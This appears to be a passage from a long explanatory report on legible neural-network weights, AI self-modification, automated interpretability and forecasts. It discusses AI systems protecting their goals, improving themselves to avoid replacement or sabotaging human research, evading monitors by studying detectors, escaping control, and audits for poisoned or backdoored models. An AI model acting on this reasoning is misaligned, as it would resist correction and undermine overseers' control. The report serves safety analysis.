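A developer would choose a legible model if the improvements that legibility made possible were worth more than the lost compute. Madsen and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of the improvement needed. Their ordinary language models had a loss proportional to C^(−0.06), where C is the training compute. If K is 100, a legible model starts with the loss of an ordinary model trained on a hundredth of the compute. Editing would have to lower that loss by 1 − 100^(−0.06), or 24%, to match an ordinary model trained on the full compute. If K is 1,000, the figure is 34%. No editing experiment so far suggests a general improvement of this size, and the legible model would also cost more to run.

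Competition makes this worse, since a rival could spend the same money on a larger dense model. Developers are more likely to pay for legible models to study than to deploy. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of these models, up to the ability of GPT-3, from 2020, or training a bridged sparse model on one narrow subject, such as deception. With bridges, the developer pays for a sparse model once and keeps running the dense one.

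An AI system trying to modify itself would face the same tradeoff. With the compute needed to train a legible successor, it could instead train a far more capable dense one, in line with the bitter lesson. It might still choose legibility if it expected to make many edits, or if it valued control over its own design more than immediate ability. It could also try to lower K by writing better training software.

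A cheaper option is to make only part of the network legible. If that part does a fraction f of the computation, the total cost is

1 − f + fK

times that of an ordinary network. With K at 100, making 1% of the network legible roughly doubles the cost, while making 10% legible multiplies it by almost 11. This could be worthwhile if a small part of the network did most of the planning, since stored facts could stay in dense weights. But the system would first have to find that part in its present weights and separate it from the rest, which already takes a good deal of legibility.

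## Would legibility let a system change itself and keep its goals?

A system might accept the drawbacks of legible weights to control how it changes, rather than to become more capable. An edit that makes a system more capable could also change its goals, and a seed AI was supposed to keep its original purpose while rewriting its code. A network that can't read its own weights has no obvious way to check whether an edit would change its goals. It might therefore avoid modifying itself, and legible weights would remove that reason for avoiding it.

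### Why a system would protect its goals

A system that pursues a goal judges a proposed change by the goal it has now. Suppose a system values only paper clips and makes 100 a day. A modification would double its speed but make it value staples instead. The new version would produce 200 staples a day and count this as a success. The present version compares no paper clips with 100 and declines. (Words like "value" and "want" mean here only that a system acts as if it had such attitudes.)

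In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to study and improve themselves unless their designers prevent it. Omohundro also expected almost all of them to protect their utility functions, the numerical scores by which they rank outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this aim goal-content integrity. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any final goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence, so a more capable version of a system won't automatically share its goals.

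According to a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom ranks goal-content integrity above self-preservation. A system whose goal is to cure a disease could accept being shut down if a better successor continued the work, but it would gain nothing by surviving with a different goal.

Both writers allow exceptions. For example, a system might visibly change its goals so that giving in to blackmail became the worst possible outcome. It might then face less blackmail, which would serve its original goals.

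A system might also change its goals by trying to state them clearly. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a program that wants to play both chess and checkers and must weigh one against the other. If its choices have depended on which game it considered first, no fixed weighting will reproduce them all. Writing down a utility function would then change some of its choices, even if the system only meant to describe them.

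### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed networks that change their own weights when, in 2003, he described a much stricter kind of self-modification, the Gödel machine. It has a program for its task, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, software, environment and utility function. It can rewrite any of its code, including the proof search, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

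The proof has to show that switching to the new code now gives higher expected utility than running the old code while searching for something better. The machine therefore won't accept a small improvement if it can show that waiting would be more valuable. It also evaluates every rewrite with its current utility function, so it would drop that function only if doing so had higher expected utility under that same function.

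Requiring the machine to prove that a rewrite helps rules out harmful rewrites only if the axioms are true. It also blocks many useful rewrites, because the machine can't prove that they help. For a large trained network, the axioms would have to describe billions of weights and the world in which the network acts. Nobody knows how to write axioms that describe that world, and a proof about the weights would have to account for how they all work together.

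### The Löbian obstacle

A proof-based system has another problem when its successor also relies on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of similar agents with the same goals, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. An agent can't approve a successor by predicting its every action, because a successor that predictable would hardly be more intelligent than the agent. The agent has to trust the successor's way of choosing actions.

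Suppose the parent and child use the same mathematical axioms and rules, T, and the child acts only after proving in T that an action is safe. The parent can confirm this by inspecting the child's design. To approve the child, it must also conclude that an action is safe whenever T proves that it is. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that T can't prove this as a general principle. Let P be any claim, such as "this reactor is safe without coolant".

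1. Suppose T accepts that if T proves P, then P is true.
2. Construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P is true". Systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can express sentences like this.
3. If T proved L, it could also check that proof and establish that L is provable. Together with L, this would give a proof of P. T can follow this reasoning, so it knows that if T proves L, then T proves P.
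4. From steps 1 and 3, if T proves L, then P is true. This is exactly what L means, so T has now proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it can conclude P.

The argument used no facts about reactors, so it works for any claim. If T included the principle for all claims, it could prove every one of them, including the false ones. So the parent can't use T to approve a child that also relies on T.

The parent could build a child that uses a weaker formal system. Let T₁ be T with the added assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₃ can approve a child using T₂, but after two more generations the chain reaches T and stops. Each child can also prove less than its parent, which seems at odds with the aim of self-improvement.

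Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found formal ways around the obstacle. In one, an agent trusts its successor's proofs as long as an unknown number k is positive, and k drops by one in each generation. The chain of successors can be as long as we like because we can start with any k, but k doesn't correspond to anything in the agent's world. In another, the agents come to believe that standard set theory is inconsistent. Both show that such trust is mathematically possible, but neither gives a real agent sensible beliefs.

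*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and outlines positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent can act on high confidence without a proof. But small doubts add up over many changes. If each of 1,000 edits independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving a system's goals, the chance that all of them do is about 37%.

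The obstacle may also matter less in practice than in theory. Engineers regularly prove useful facts about particular programs, although no method can do this for every program. Editing a trained network raises a more basic problem, because the editor would first need a precise statement of the goals to preserve.

### Salib's argument for holding back

Many people worry that a highly capable AI could have goals that conflict with theirs. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI has the same reason to worry about a more capable successor. He applies this argument both to an AI that builds a separate system and to one that modifies itself, because either could produce a system with goals the original would reject.

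The AI might try to prevent this by copying its objective function, the formula that determined its rewards during training. If that formula rewards an AI only for the paper clips it makes itself, it will reward the successor only for the successor's own paper clips, and the two AIs will compete for metal.

Training an AI and its successor on the same reward wouldn't solve the problem either, because an AI's learned goals can differ from its training objective. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI trained to make paper clips might learn to value bending metal, while a successor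 with the same objective might learn to value casting it.

The AI would therefore need to pass on the goals it actually learned. Salib describes these as "spread chaotically across billions of parameters", so the AI would have to interpret its own network first. Whether it holds back depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk, and give an improved version its own goals. Salib calls this last ability alignment.

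| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Recognising risk, then the others in either order | Waits until it can improve itself safely |
| Self-improvement, recognising risk, alignment | Improves itself at first, then pauses |
| Self-improvement, alignment, recognising risk | Improves itself without pausing |
| Alignment, then the others in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can |

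Salib expects AI systems to recognise the risk of improving themselves before they are able to do it, and to solve alignment last. Most people can understand the risk, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off around human ability, at least if the decision were up to the AI systems. He also suggests that a few such systems could agree not to improve themselves and show one another their code as proof, but notes that this works only if they can understand that code.

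### Objections to Salib

Some improvements, such as adding a calculator or running on faster processors, seem unlikely to change a system's goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe but doubts it is completely safe. A human mind running thousands of times faster would face different opportunities and might come to prefer different things.

A system could also make small changes, test each one, and return to a backup if its goals began to shift. Salib, who comments on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, replied that a version with new goals wouldn't want to go back. He thought a system might detect the shift just beforehand, but probably only if it had solved interpretability. His objection is weaker if an unedited copy stays in control, as in Fan and colleagues' self-editing experiment. A cautious system could do the same, provided the original could recognise a change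 in goals and restrain a more capable copy.

Salib's argument also depends on how much risk a system will accept. Suppose an improved version would achieve m times as much of the original's goal if it kept that goal, and nothing otherwise. Let p be the probability that it keeps the goal, and s the probability that people replace the original if it stays as it is. The change then has the higher expected value if

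p × m > 1 − s

If m is 10 and nobody plans to replace the original, p has to be above 10%. If replacement is 80% likely, p only has to be above 2%. The formula assumes that ten times the achievement is ten times as good, and that a failed successor is no worse than nothing. A system that preferred a safe, modest result would need a higher p. But an AI that recognises the risk may still improve itself, especially if people are about to replace it. Salib also considers replacement, but as a reason for AI systems to sabotage human research.

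Systems that care little about keeping their goals would have no reason to wait, so they might be the first to improve themselves. Developers can also order the changes. The models that edited themselves in 2026 did so because researchers asked them to, and the researchers scored the edits on mathematics, not on whether the models had kept their goals. Salib's argument is about systems that plan around their own goals and excludes tools that people use to improve AI, so those experiments don't refute it. They show, however, that self-modification can begin without a system that plans around its own goals.

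### Would legible weights remove the brake?

On Salib's account, legibility would remove much of the difficulty of keeping goals through self-modification. A system that could read its learned goals and write them into an improved version would no longer face the main problem he describes.

A system might not need to read its goals in full to keep them. Training a new network sets every weight again, whereas a direct edit leaves most weights unchanged. If the system knew which weights its goals depended on, it could leave those alone and improve its memory or arithmetic by editing others. Locating its goals requires only the second level of legibility, so self-modification could look acceptable well before the system could verify that everything else was unchanged.

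A system could leave the weights that encode its goals unchanged and still end up with different goals. A goal depends on the concepts used to express it, so the system would have to preserve those too, and edits that change one fact often disturb others. Suppose a medical system aims to reduce suffering, and an edit changes how it recognises suffering. It will then pursue something different, even if the weights that rank its plans are identical.

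### Are goals a findable part of a network?

Planning systems plausibly have such a part. A system that compares many possible plans needs some way to score their results, and training may favour using the same scoring for all of them because it is efficient. But behaviour can look purposeful without such a part. A bacterium divides without containing any representation of reproduction, and a network might likewise consist of many habits that happened to work in training.

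The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote is a useful test because its mechanism is fully readable. The goal of the game is to break bricks, but the network ignores them and follows the ball, so that goal isn't represented anywhere in its weights.

An editor could still preserve the network's good play, but only by preserving the whole mechanism. The apparent goal also depends on the game, since the same weights fail when the board is mirrored. For a system like this, keeping the same goals would have to mean behaving the same way in a specified range of situations.

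Evidence from one small network with a fixed strategy can't settle the question for systems that plan. In those systems, researchers could look for a part that, when changed, redirects the system in many unfamiliar situations without damaging its abilities. If the agent that collected keys had a separate representation of their value, changing that representation should alter the agent's route through new layouts without impairing its ability to navigate. If researchers had to change a different response for each layout, "valuing keys" would just describe a set of habits.

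Even a successful edit would need careful interpretation, because it can change a behaviour without changing the part of the model that normally produces it. Salib's claim that goals are scattered across the weights is an assumption rather than a measured result.

Language models complicate the question further because their prompts contain some of their goals. A system can copy the instruction "help the customer, but be careful with private data" word for word into its successor's prompt, but how the successor applies "careful" still depends on its weights.

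### What can an audit of the weights detect?

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could recognise a harmful model by reading its weights. They trained a clean language model with 190 million weights and two poisoned versions, which produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. The training data for one version included poisoned examples throughout. The other was the clean model with some extra training on those examples. Astra received the clean model and one poisoned model as text files and had to identify the poisoned one without running any code.

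In all ten attempts, Astra identified the model that had been poisoned throughout training. It found that some rarely used tokens had trained weights in that model but seemed untouched in the clean one, and wrongly concluded that these tokens triggered the harmful behaviour. Their weights had probably been trained by the gibberish, which used tokens from the whole vocabulary.

For the model poisoned at the end, Astra was right in seven of ten attempts, and guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. It usually concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing too early. This model is the more relevant case for self-modification, because it was the original network plus small changes spread over its weights. Unlike a system that makes a deliberate edit, a system that trains its successor does not even know which weights it changed.

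The harder tests used adapters that changed a Qwen model's behaviour. Two were harmless and made the model talk as if to a child or sound gloomy, while two malicious ones made it lie or run a scam.

| What Astra had to find | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Malicious adapter, compared with a harmless one | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger, lower reasoning effort | 13 of 32 |
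| Adapter with a hidden trigger, higher reasoning effort | 17 of 32 |

Guessing would get at least 23 of 32 right only about 1% of the time, but all 32 comparisons used the same four adapters. Astra may have picked up on an accidental difference between them, since it mostly discussed which layers had the largest weights. It never explained what the malicious adapters did. With the hidden triggers, which made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help, Astra did no better than chance and found neither the keyword nor the behaviour in any of 64 attempts.

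A warning that one network looks suspicious could still help an auditor, but it wouldn't show a system whether its modified self had the same goals. Astra also started with the information that one of the two networks was bad. Letting Astra use code would probably improve its results.

### Proof, inspection and testing

Testing is the easiest way to check a modified system, and the self-editing experiments relied on it. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests, that limit is 0.1%, so a system that makes a million decisions could still fail up to 1,000 times.

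That calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the system will meet later. The key-collecting agent could have passed any number of tests in rooms with more chests than keys, because the goal of collecting keys and the goal of opening chests led to the same behaviour there. A hidden trigger causes the same problem, and so would a successor that behaved well only during tests.

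Inspection can in principle reveal what a network would do in untested situations, because its weights are the same in every situation. Astra's audits show that this is far from working on language models. But inspection and testing can correct each other. If Astra had been able to run the poisoned model on the tokens it suspected, it could have found that they weren't the trigger and kept looking. An editor that understood the key-collecting agent even partly would have reason to test it in a room with too many keys.

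Proof would give the strongest assurance, but only about a precise statement. Michaud and colleagues could prove that an extracted program adds any two binary numbers because addition has an exact definition. If researchers found a separate part of a network that scored its plans, they could prove that an edit had left that part's weights unchanged by comparing the weight files from before and after. But they would have to understand the rest of the network to show that the part still received information with the same meaning.

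A cautious system could therefore use proof for the small algorithms it rewrites, and inspect everything else to decide where to test it. It would also have good reason to keep an unedited copy of itself to accept or reject each change. With present methods, that copy would rely almost entirely on tests.

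## What would legible weights change for AI progress and for safety?

With legible weights, an AI system could check its own edits, and its overseers could check the system. Understanding the weights could also reveal ways to make the system more capable, so people disagree about whether AI systems should do interpretability work at all.

### The argument that automated interpretability is dangerous

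__RicG__ took down the first version of *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* after a reader warned that it might give someone a dangerous idea. An expanded version followed once OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 was explaining the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The argument has five steps:

1. An AI becomes good enough at interpretability to work out how its own network thinks.
2. It writes down what it finds as algorithms.
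3. It improves the algorithms as code.
4. Each improvement helps it find the next, so its ability grows quickly without new training runs.
5. The training that made it behave well does not keep up with its new abilities.

__RicG__ concludes that such a system would probably escape control and kill everyone.

Current agents are far from understanding a whole network, since they still make mistakes about single attention heads. __RicG__ thinks even a very capable AI might need a couple of years to understand itself comprehensively.

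To show that networks can become algorithms, __RicG__ cites a small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2). Researchers reverse-engineered the network and found a roundabout method that a programmer could replace with about three instructions. __RicG__ also notes that one can write any network as a single mathematical function. However, that function would contain the same billions of numbers and be no easier to improve.

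One commenter, who had worked with neural networks for about two decades, replied that arithmetic is a special case. Planning, for example, needs a search through possible actions and a sense of which ones are promising. With ten actions at each of six steps, there are a million plans. If a network picks the best three actions at each step, only 729 remain. The search takes a few lines of code, but the judgement that narrows it is in the weights. The commenter also objected that fixed code can't keep learning from data as a network can. __RicG__ answered that people have hardly explored the alternatives to neural networks. That is a good reason to be uncertain, but it isn't evidence that better algorithms exist.

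__RicG__ writes the assumption of accelerating progress as k > 1. If k is the ratio of each improvement to the one before, then a k of 1.2 makes the eleventh improvement about six times as large as the first. In Zhang and Li's five rounds of self-editing, the gains showed no sign of growing.

Even rapid improvement would be dangerous mainly if the system had bad goals or lost good ones while improving. The same commenter expected an aligned system to stay aligned as it refined itself. __RicG__ doubts that people would learn how to align a mind by understanding it.

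### Which gains have any evidence?

Legible weights could help an AI remove faults, use less compute, copy skills between networks or invent better algorithms. The evidence is strongest for removing faults. In *Self-WSP*, the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B edited its own weights, and each edited version proposed the next edit. Its accuracy rose about fivefold on GSM8K and more than threefold on MATH-500, sometimes after a change to a handful of numbers. But many of the edits it kept made it worse. A model this weak is unlikely to have understood much about its weights, so the result mostly shows that a large fault is easy to reduce. Larger models probably have fewer such faults.

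Reducing the compute that models need doesn't seem to require legible weights. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion weights that turns a written description of a task, such as repairing badly formatted data, into a small add-on that lets a model with 0.6 billion weights do the task on a local machine. According to *Position: Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality*, models that generate weights often match fine-tuning while using far less compute to adapt a network. These methods produce useful weights without explaining them. Agents in the WeightBench experiments did badly when they had to compress networks by understanding them.

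There is a little evidence that skills can be copied between networks. The editing programs that Claude wrote for image classifiers also worked on separately trained networks, because they could search each one for the right neurons. Copying a reasoning skill between large language models would be much harder, since someone would first have to identify everything the skill depends on.

Better algorithms would be the most important result of legible weights, but there is the least evidence for them. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* compares interpretability tools to the microscope, which contributed more to biology than to diagnosis. The company expects that seeing more closely how training changes a network will suggest better ways to train it. Unlike the improvements __RicG__ imagines, these would still require training runs.

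AI systems are already speeding up AI research without legible weights, so legible weights would add to an existing acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses a METR report that Anthropic commissioned. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they previously had in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. In *AI #193*, thezvi quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the company may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

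### What could still limit the pace?

If most of a model's ability comes from detailed knowledge and learned judgement, better algorithms can improve only part of that ability. No one knows how large that part is.

Every change also needs checking, and small gains are expensive to detect. Suppose a model answers a fraction p of problems correctly, and an edit raises this by g. If the old and new versions each answer their own random sample, the number of problems needed in each sample for the gain to be twice the standard error is roughly

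n = 8p(1 − p) / g²

If a system answers 60% of problems correctly and a new version gains one percentage point, each version must answer about 19,000 problems to confirm the gain. A half-point gain requires about 77,000. Giving both versions the same problems reduces these numbers, but halving the gain still quadruples the testing. A system that has already made its largest improvements would therefore need more and more testing to confirm the remaining ones.

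The Chinese technology site Huxiu cites work called "RSI Tax", in which checking made up 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement. If the split were similar for weight editing, an AI that wrote edits for free would reduce the total cost by only 6% to 25%.

__RicG__ imagines an AI that needs only its weights, pen and paper. It would have to predict the effects of an edit reliably enough to need hardly any tests, which is close to the fifth level of legibility. How fast the scenario unfolds therefore depends more on verifying changes than on thinking of them.

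Compute sets another limit, because the AI needs it to think and to test its edits. More hardware could let many copies try edits at once, but an edit that builds on an earlier one has to wait for it. That wait might be short, since each of the sessions behind the largest gains Fan and colleagues reported took a few hours on one GPU. At six hours a session, a system could complete 1,460 in a year, while a developer whose training runs take three months could complete four. __RicG__ is right that editing could be much faster than retraining, but it is far from clear that each edit would improve the AI enough for the speed to matter.

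### The case for legible weights as a safety tool

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that many of the risks of AI come from not knowing how it works. His main example is deception. Testing a model's behaviour is an unreliable way to find out whether it deceives people, much like trying to catch terrorists by asking people if they are terrorists. Opacity also makes it hard to settle how serious the risk is, because researchers can't observe a model planning a deception.

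Amodei expects other benefits. Developers now discover jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards, one at a time. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model had and how prompts reached it, they might block jailbreaks systematically. Companies could also use AI for decisions that the law requires them to explain, such as whether to approve a mortgage. His long-term aim is a "brain scan" that finds most of a model's problems before release. Developers would then fix them and scan the model again.

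Anthropic has tried a small version of this. One team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find. Amodei's essay set a target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and he was more confident of a mature scan within five to ten years. GPT-6 Astra failed to find hidden triggers in modified models, which shows that automated audits still need much improvement.

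Goodfire wants to design models as well as inspect them. It cites an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model seemed "off", but they didn't identify a cause. Goodfire argues that better tools could have traced the flattery to a change inside the model. It says engineers could then correct that change, and eventually shape a model's internal mechanisms during training instead of repairing them afterwards. The company sells this kind of work, so it has a commercial reason for optimism, but OpenAI's release of the faulty update supports Goodfire's criticism of present methods.

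### Can anyone separate the safe uses from the dangerous ones?

__RicG__ supports using interpretability to correct a system but opposes using it to make the system more capable. Repairing Qwen's reasoning loops did both, because correcting the fault also raised the model's mathematics score. Goodfire expects its tools to improve training and efficiency as well as safety.

__RicG__ hopes for a middle point, where people understand enough to detect deception but an AI doesn't understand enough to redesign itself. This seems possible, because finding the cause of a deceptive answer requires only the second level of legibility, while redesign requires the fourth. The middle point wouldn't last if developers wanted to certify that a system was safe in every situation, because that requires the fifth level, which would also let an AI edit itself with very little testing.

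A system that understood its own weights might also defeat the tools that monitor it. One commenter pointed out that the system would have to know how a detector worked and control its own internal state well enough to avoid triggering it. Direct access to its weights would make both easier. Overseers would therefore need a detector that the system couldn't study or edit.

Hindustan Times reports that some observers of the MIT experiments on weight-space programming feared runaway self-improvement, while others hoped that AI systems could help people catch misbehaviour. Maxime Fournes of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, called the work reckless. The edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, so his criticism makes most sense as an objection to where the research might lead. Fazl Barez said that the day we comprehensively understand the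 most advanced models would be "the happiest day of my life", but he doubts that this work achieves that and thinks it is still a long way off.

### Proposed restrictions

The broadest restriction that __RicG__ proposes would bar intelligent machines from interpretability, leaving it to people and narrow tools. This would remove the main way of applying interpretability to large models. Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full-time. If 150 people divided GPT-2 XL's neurons among them, each would have 2,048 to explain, and current models are far larger. The restriction could also leave people less able to detect dangerous behaviour in systems that developers kept building. A commenter on the essay defended OpenAI's project for this reason, arguing that it helped people check a model and that the danger would come from removing people from the process.

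__RicG__ also suggests keeping interpretability work secret once it starts to reveal how models think. Secrecy might slow careless developers, but it would prevent outsiders from checking the claims. The Turing Institute could test the MIT results and correct the impression they left within days because MIT had published them. Amodei wants more companies and universities to work on interpretability, which is hard to combine with secrecy.

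A narrower rule would stop an AI from reading its own weights. A company that keeps its weights private could probably adopt this with little disruption, since few ordinary tasks require such access. But the company would give up self-repair, and the rule would do little if a different model could make the same edits. An AI might also get around the rule by training a "twin" on similar data and studying that. One commenter replied that the twin would be less useful because it would have different weights and perhaps different goals. The twin could still be informative, since Claude's editing programs worked on separately trained networks. __RicG__ would extend the ban to copies, but the ban would probably have to cover similar models too.

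Nobody can enforce such a rule on models that anyone can download, such as the one that edited itself in Fan and colleagues' experiments. The rule could also become unenforceable for a company's private model if someone stole its weights.

Amodei thought it too early to require interpretability tests by law, because nobody could yet specify what companies should have to do. He proposed that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. Disclosure takes little effort and lets outsiders compare companies, but it doesn't stop a dangerous edit. He also supports limiting chip exports to China, which he hopes would give democracies a lead of a year or two and time to improve interpretability. This would work only if companies use the lead to improve safety instead of building more powerful models.

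Fan and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate every model that another model produces, for safety as well as ability, and that a person approve it before use. Weight edits suit this process better than training does, because people can read and reverse the edits.

Review would cause delays, and reviewers under pressure may stop checking carefully. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they can't check an AI agent's work in time. He suggests measuring how long people take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. If that takes two days and a system makes four edits a day, it can build eight more edits on a bad one before anyone objects.

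Cao was discussing AI-written code, and weight edits can be harder to judge. The best self-edit raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers. Anyone can read that instruction without knowing what else it will change. Reviewers would need their own tests, which the editing system had not seen, and enough time to run them before the next edit.

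## When might AI systems become able to redesign their own weights?

Hardly anyone has predicted when AI systems might be able to redesign their own weights. The dates people quote are mostly for detecting problems in a model, understanding a whole network, or automating AI research. A company could achieve any of these without having a model that can redesign itself.

### Detecting problems by 2027

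In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As a prediction, he was willing to "bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worried that this would be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

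Anthropic has a commercial interest in interpretability. Amodei said the company would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions, and that it was investing in interpretability startups.

Public evidence from November 2026 suggests that the target is a long way off. In the Turing Institute's audits, Astra found no hidden trigger in 64 attempts, but it had to work without running code, and Anthropic may have better tools that it hasn't published. Meeting the target would be weak evidence that an AI system could redesign its own weights, since an auditor can detect a problem without knowing how to build something better.

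### Understanding everything by 2028

Eric Ho, the founder and chief executive of Goodfire, made a bolder prediction in mid-2025. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, he was asked whether people would ever confidently understand the features, circuits and weights of a neural network. He answered that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out".

One reason for his optimism is that language models now write many of the explanations, so interpretability should improve as the models do. But he also thought that success might require a new idea of what the basic units of a network's computation are, and researchers can't plan when they will have that idea.

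Ho's company depends on this research succeeding, and an optimistic forecast could help it raise money. Anthropic is one of its investors, and IBTimes UK reports that it was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

Ho doesn't expect people to write networks weight by weight, even if he is right about 2028. He compared the future of AI development to growing a bonsai tree, in which people guide the growth and prune some branches, and said "we're not going to hand-prune every single weight". He also said that Goodfire hadn't yet worked out how to make precise edits without side effects. The company has since added a research programme called Intentional Design. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes it as an effort to control what models learn during training. This is closer to the guided growth Ho described than to a seed AI rewriting itself.

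Cammarata, also at Goodfire, gave no year. In his October 2026 essay, he argues that networks use one learning principle, that modern tools make them easier to study, and that each thing researchers understand helps with the next. These steps don't imply a date. He ends his main argument by suggesting that interpretability might be far more tractable than people had assumed, "possibly in the near term", but he labels this step highly speculative.

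Reactions to the essay were divided. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that many of the most excited people worked at OpenAI but not on interpretability, while interpretability researchers thought the essay was merely fine. Dean Ball of OpenAI said the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. But he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that interpretability was still "very far from being solved" and that Cammarata might be wrong about what his findings mean.

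### Automating AI research by 2028

OpenAI's target is about research in general. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2025 livestream that the company was working to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. OpenAI still had this target in September 2026. Such promises can also help a company raise money. Axios reports that Richard Socher, the chief executive of You.com, was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars for a startup with a similar aim.

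Socher's case for automation is that "AI is code, and AI can code". This is true of the software that trains a network, and an automated researcher could improve that software without interpreting any weights. Meeting OpenAI's target would therefore not require the weights to be legible.

Automated researchers could make weights legible sooner by working on interpretability. Suppose that, from 2028, human researchers would need another 20 years to make redesign possible. If automated researchers took over that year and worked ten times as fast, they would finish in 2030. If they only doubled the pace, they would finish in 2038. Nobody knows the right numbers, and a company might prefer to use its automated researchers to improve training instead.

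*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, comes closest to a forecast of self-redesign. Early in the story, an AI company can't tell whether its model is really honest, because a conclusive answer would require more advanced mechanistic interpretability.

In the ending where the AI race continues, a system called Agent-4 comes to understand its own thinking and designs its successor in late 2027. According to a footnote, ordinary code might by then replace significant parts of the opaque network, which would let the AI quickly understand and change them. This is very similar to what __RicG__ feared. The scenario describes one path that its writers find plausible, so it doesn't give a probability for 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't sell interpretability tools, but they do want people to take the risks of fast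 AI progress seriously. As of November 2026, the early part of the story still matched reality better than the later part.

### What do prediction markets say?

On Manifold, people bet play money on questions that users write. The most relevant question with many traders is *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*. It resolves to yes if Yudkowsky judges that someone has found a pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. On 9 May 2026, the probability of yes stood at 26%, with 789 traders.

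A fact stored in a network, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, doesn't count, because early AI programs could already store such facts. An old statistical method that a network had rediscovered wouldn't count either. A discovery that did count would suggest that networks contain ideas about thinking that are new to people, which could be useful for redesign. But traders had to predict Yudkowsky's verdict as well as the research, and the May price predates Cammarata's essay and the MIT experiments.

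The other markets are less informative:

- *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33% on 19 April 2026, with only eight traders. Despite its title, it is a bet on whether researchers will ever agree that they fully understand GPT-2. It has no deadline, so it can't resolve to no.
- In a September 2025 copy of *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get via mechanistic interpretability*, traders gave a 64% chance that some company would earn at least $10 million from such work in 2028. A company could earn that much by diagnosing models without being able to redesign them.
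- *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* has already resolved, at 14%. It tracked a list that Neel Nanda published in December 2022. The number of problems with existing work rose from 12 in July 2023 to about 28 at the start of 2025, and a problem could count without anyone having solved it.

### Why sceptics expect only partial understanding

Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but he had become less ambitious by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast. In his introduction, Wiblin suggests that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", provided they also use other methods. That could be enough to notice a dangerous plan, because several concepts might reveal it. Editing weights leaves less room for error, because a change could damage concepts that nobody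 has identified.

Some of those concepts may be very hard to find. Hyperdimensional reports that Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who helped start the field, has said that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If he is right, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

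The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is even more pessimistic. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* quotes him as saying in October 2024 that he didn't think people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, "for fundamental reasons". He hoped instead to break the process an AI uses to reach its answers into parts that people can interpret.

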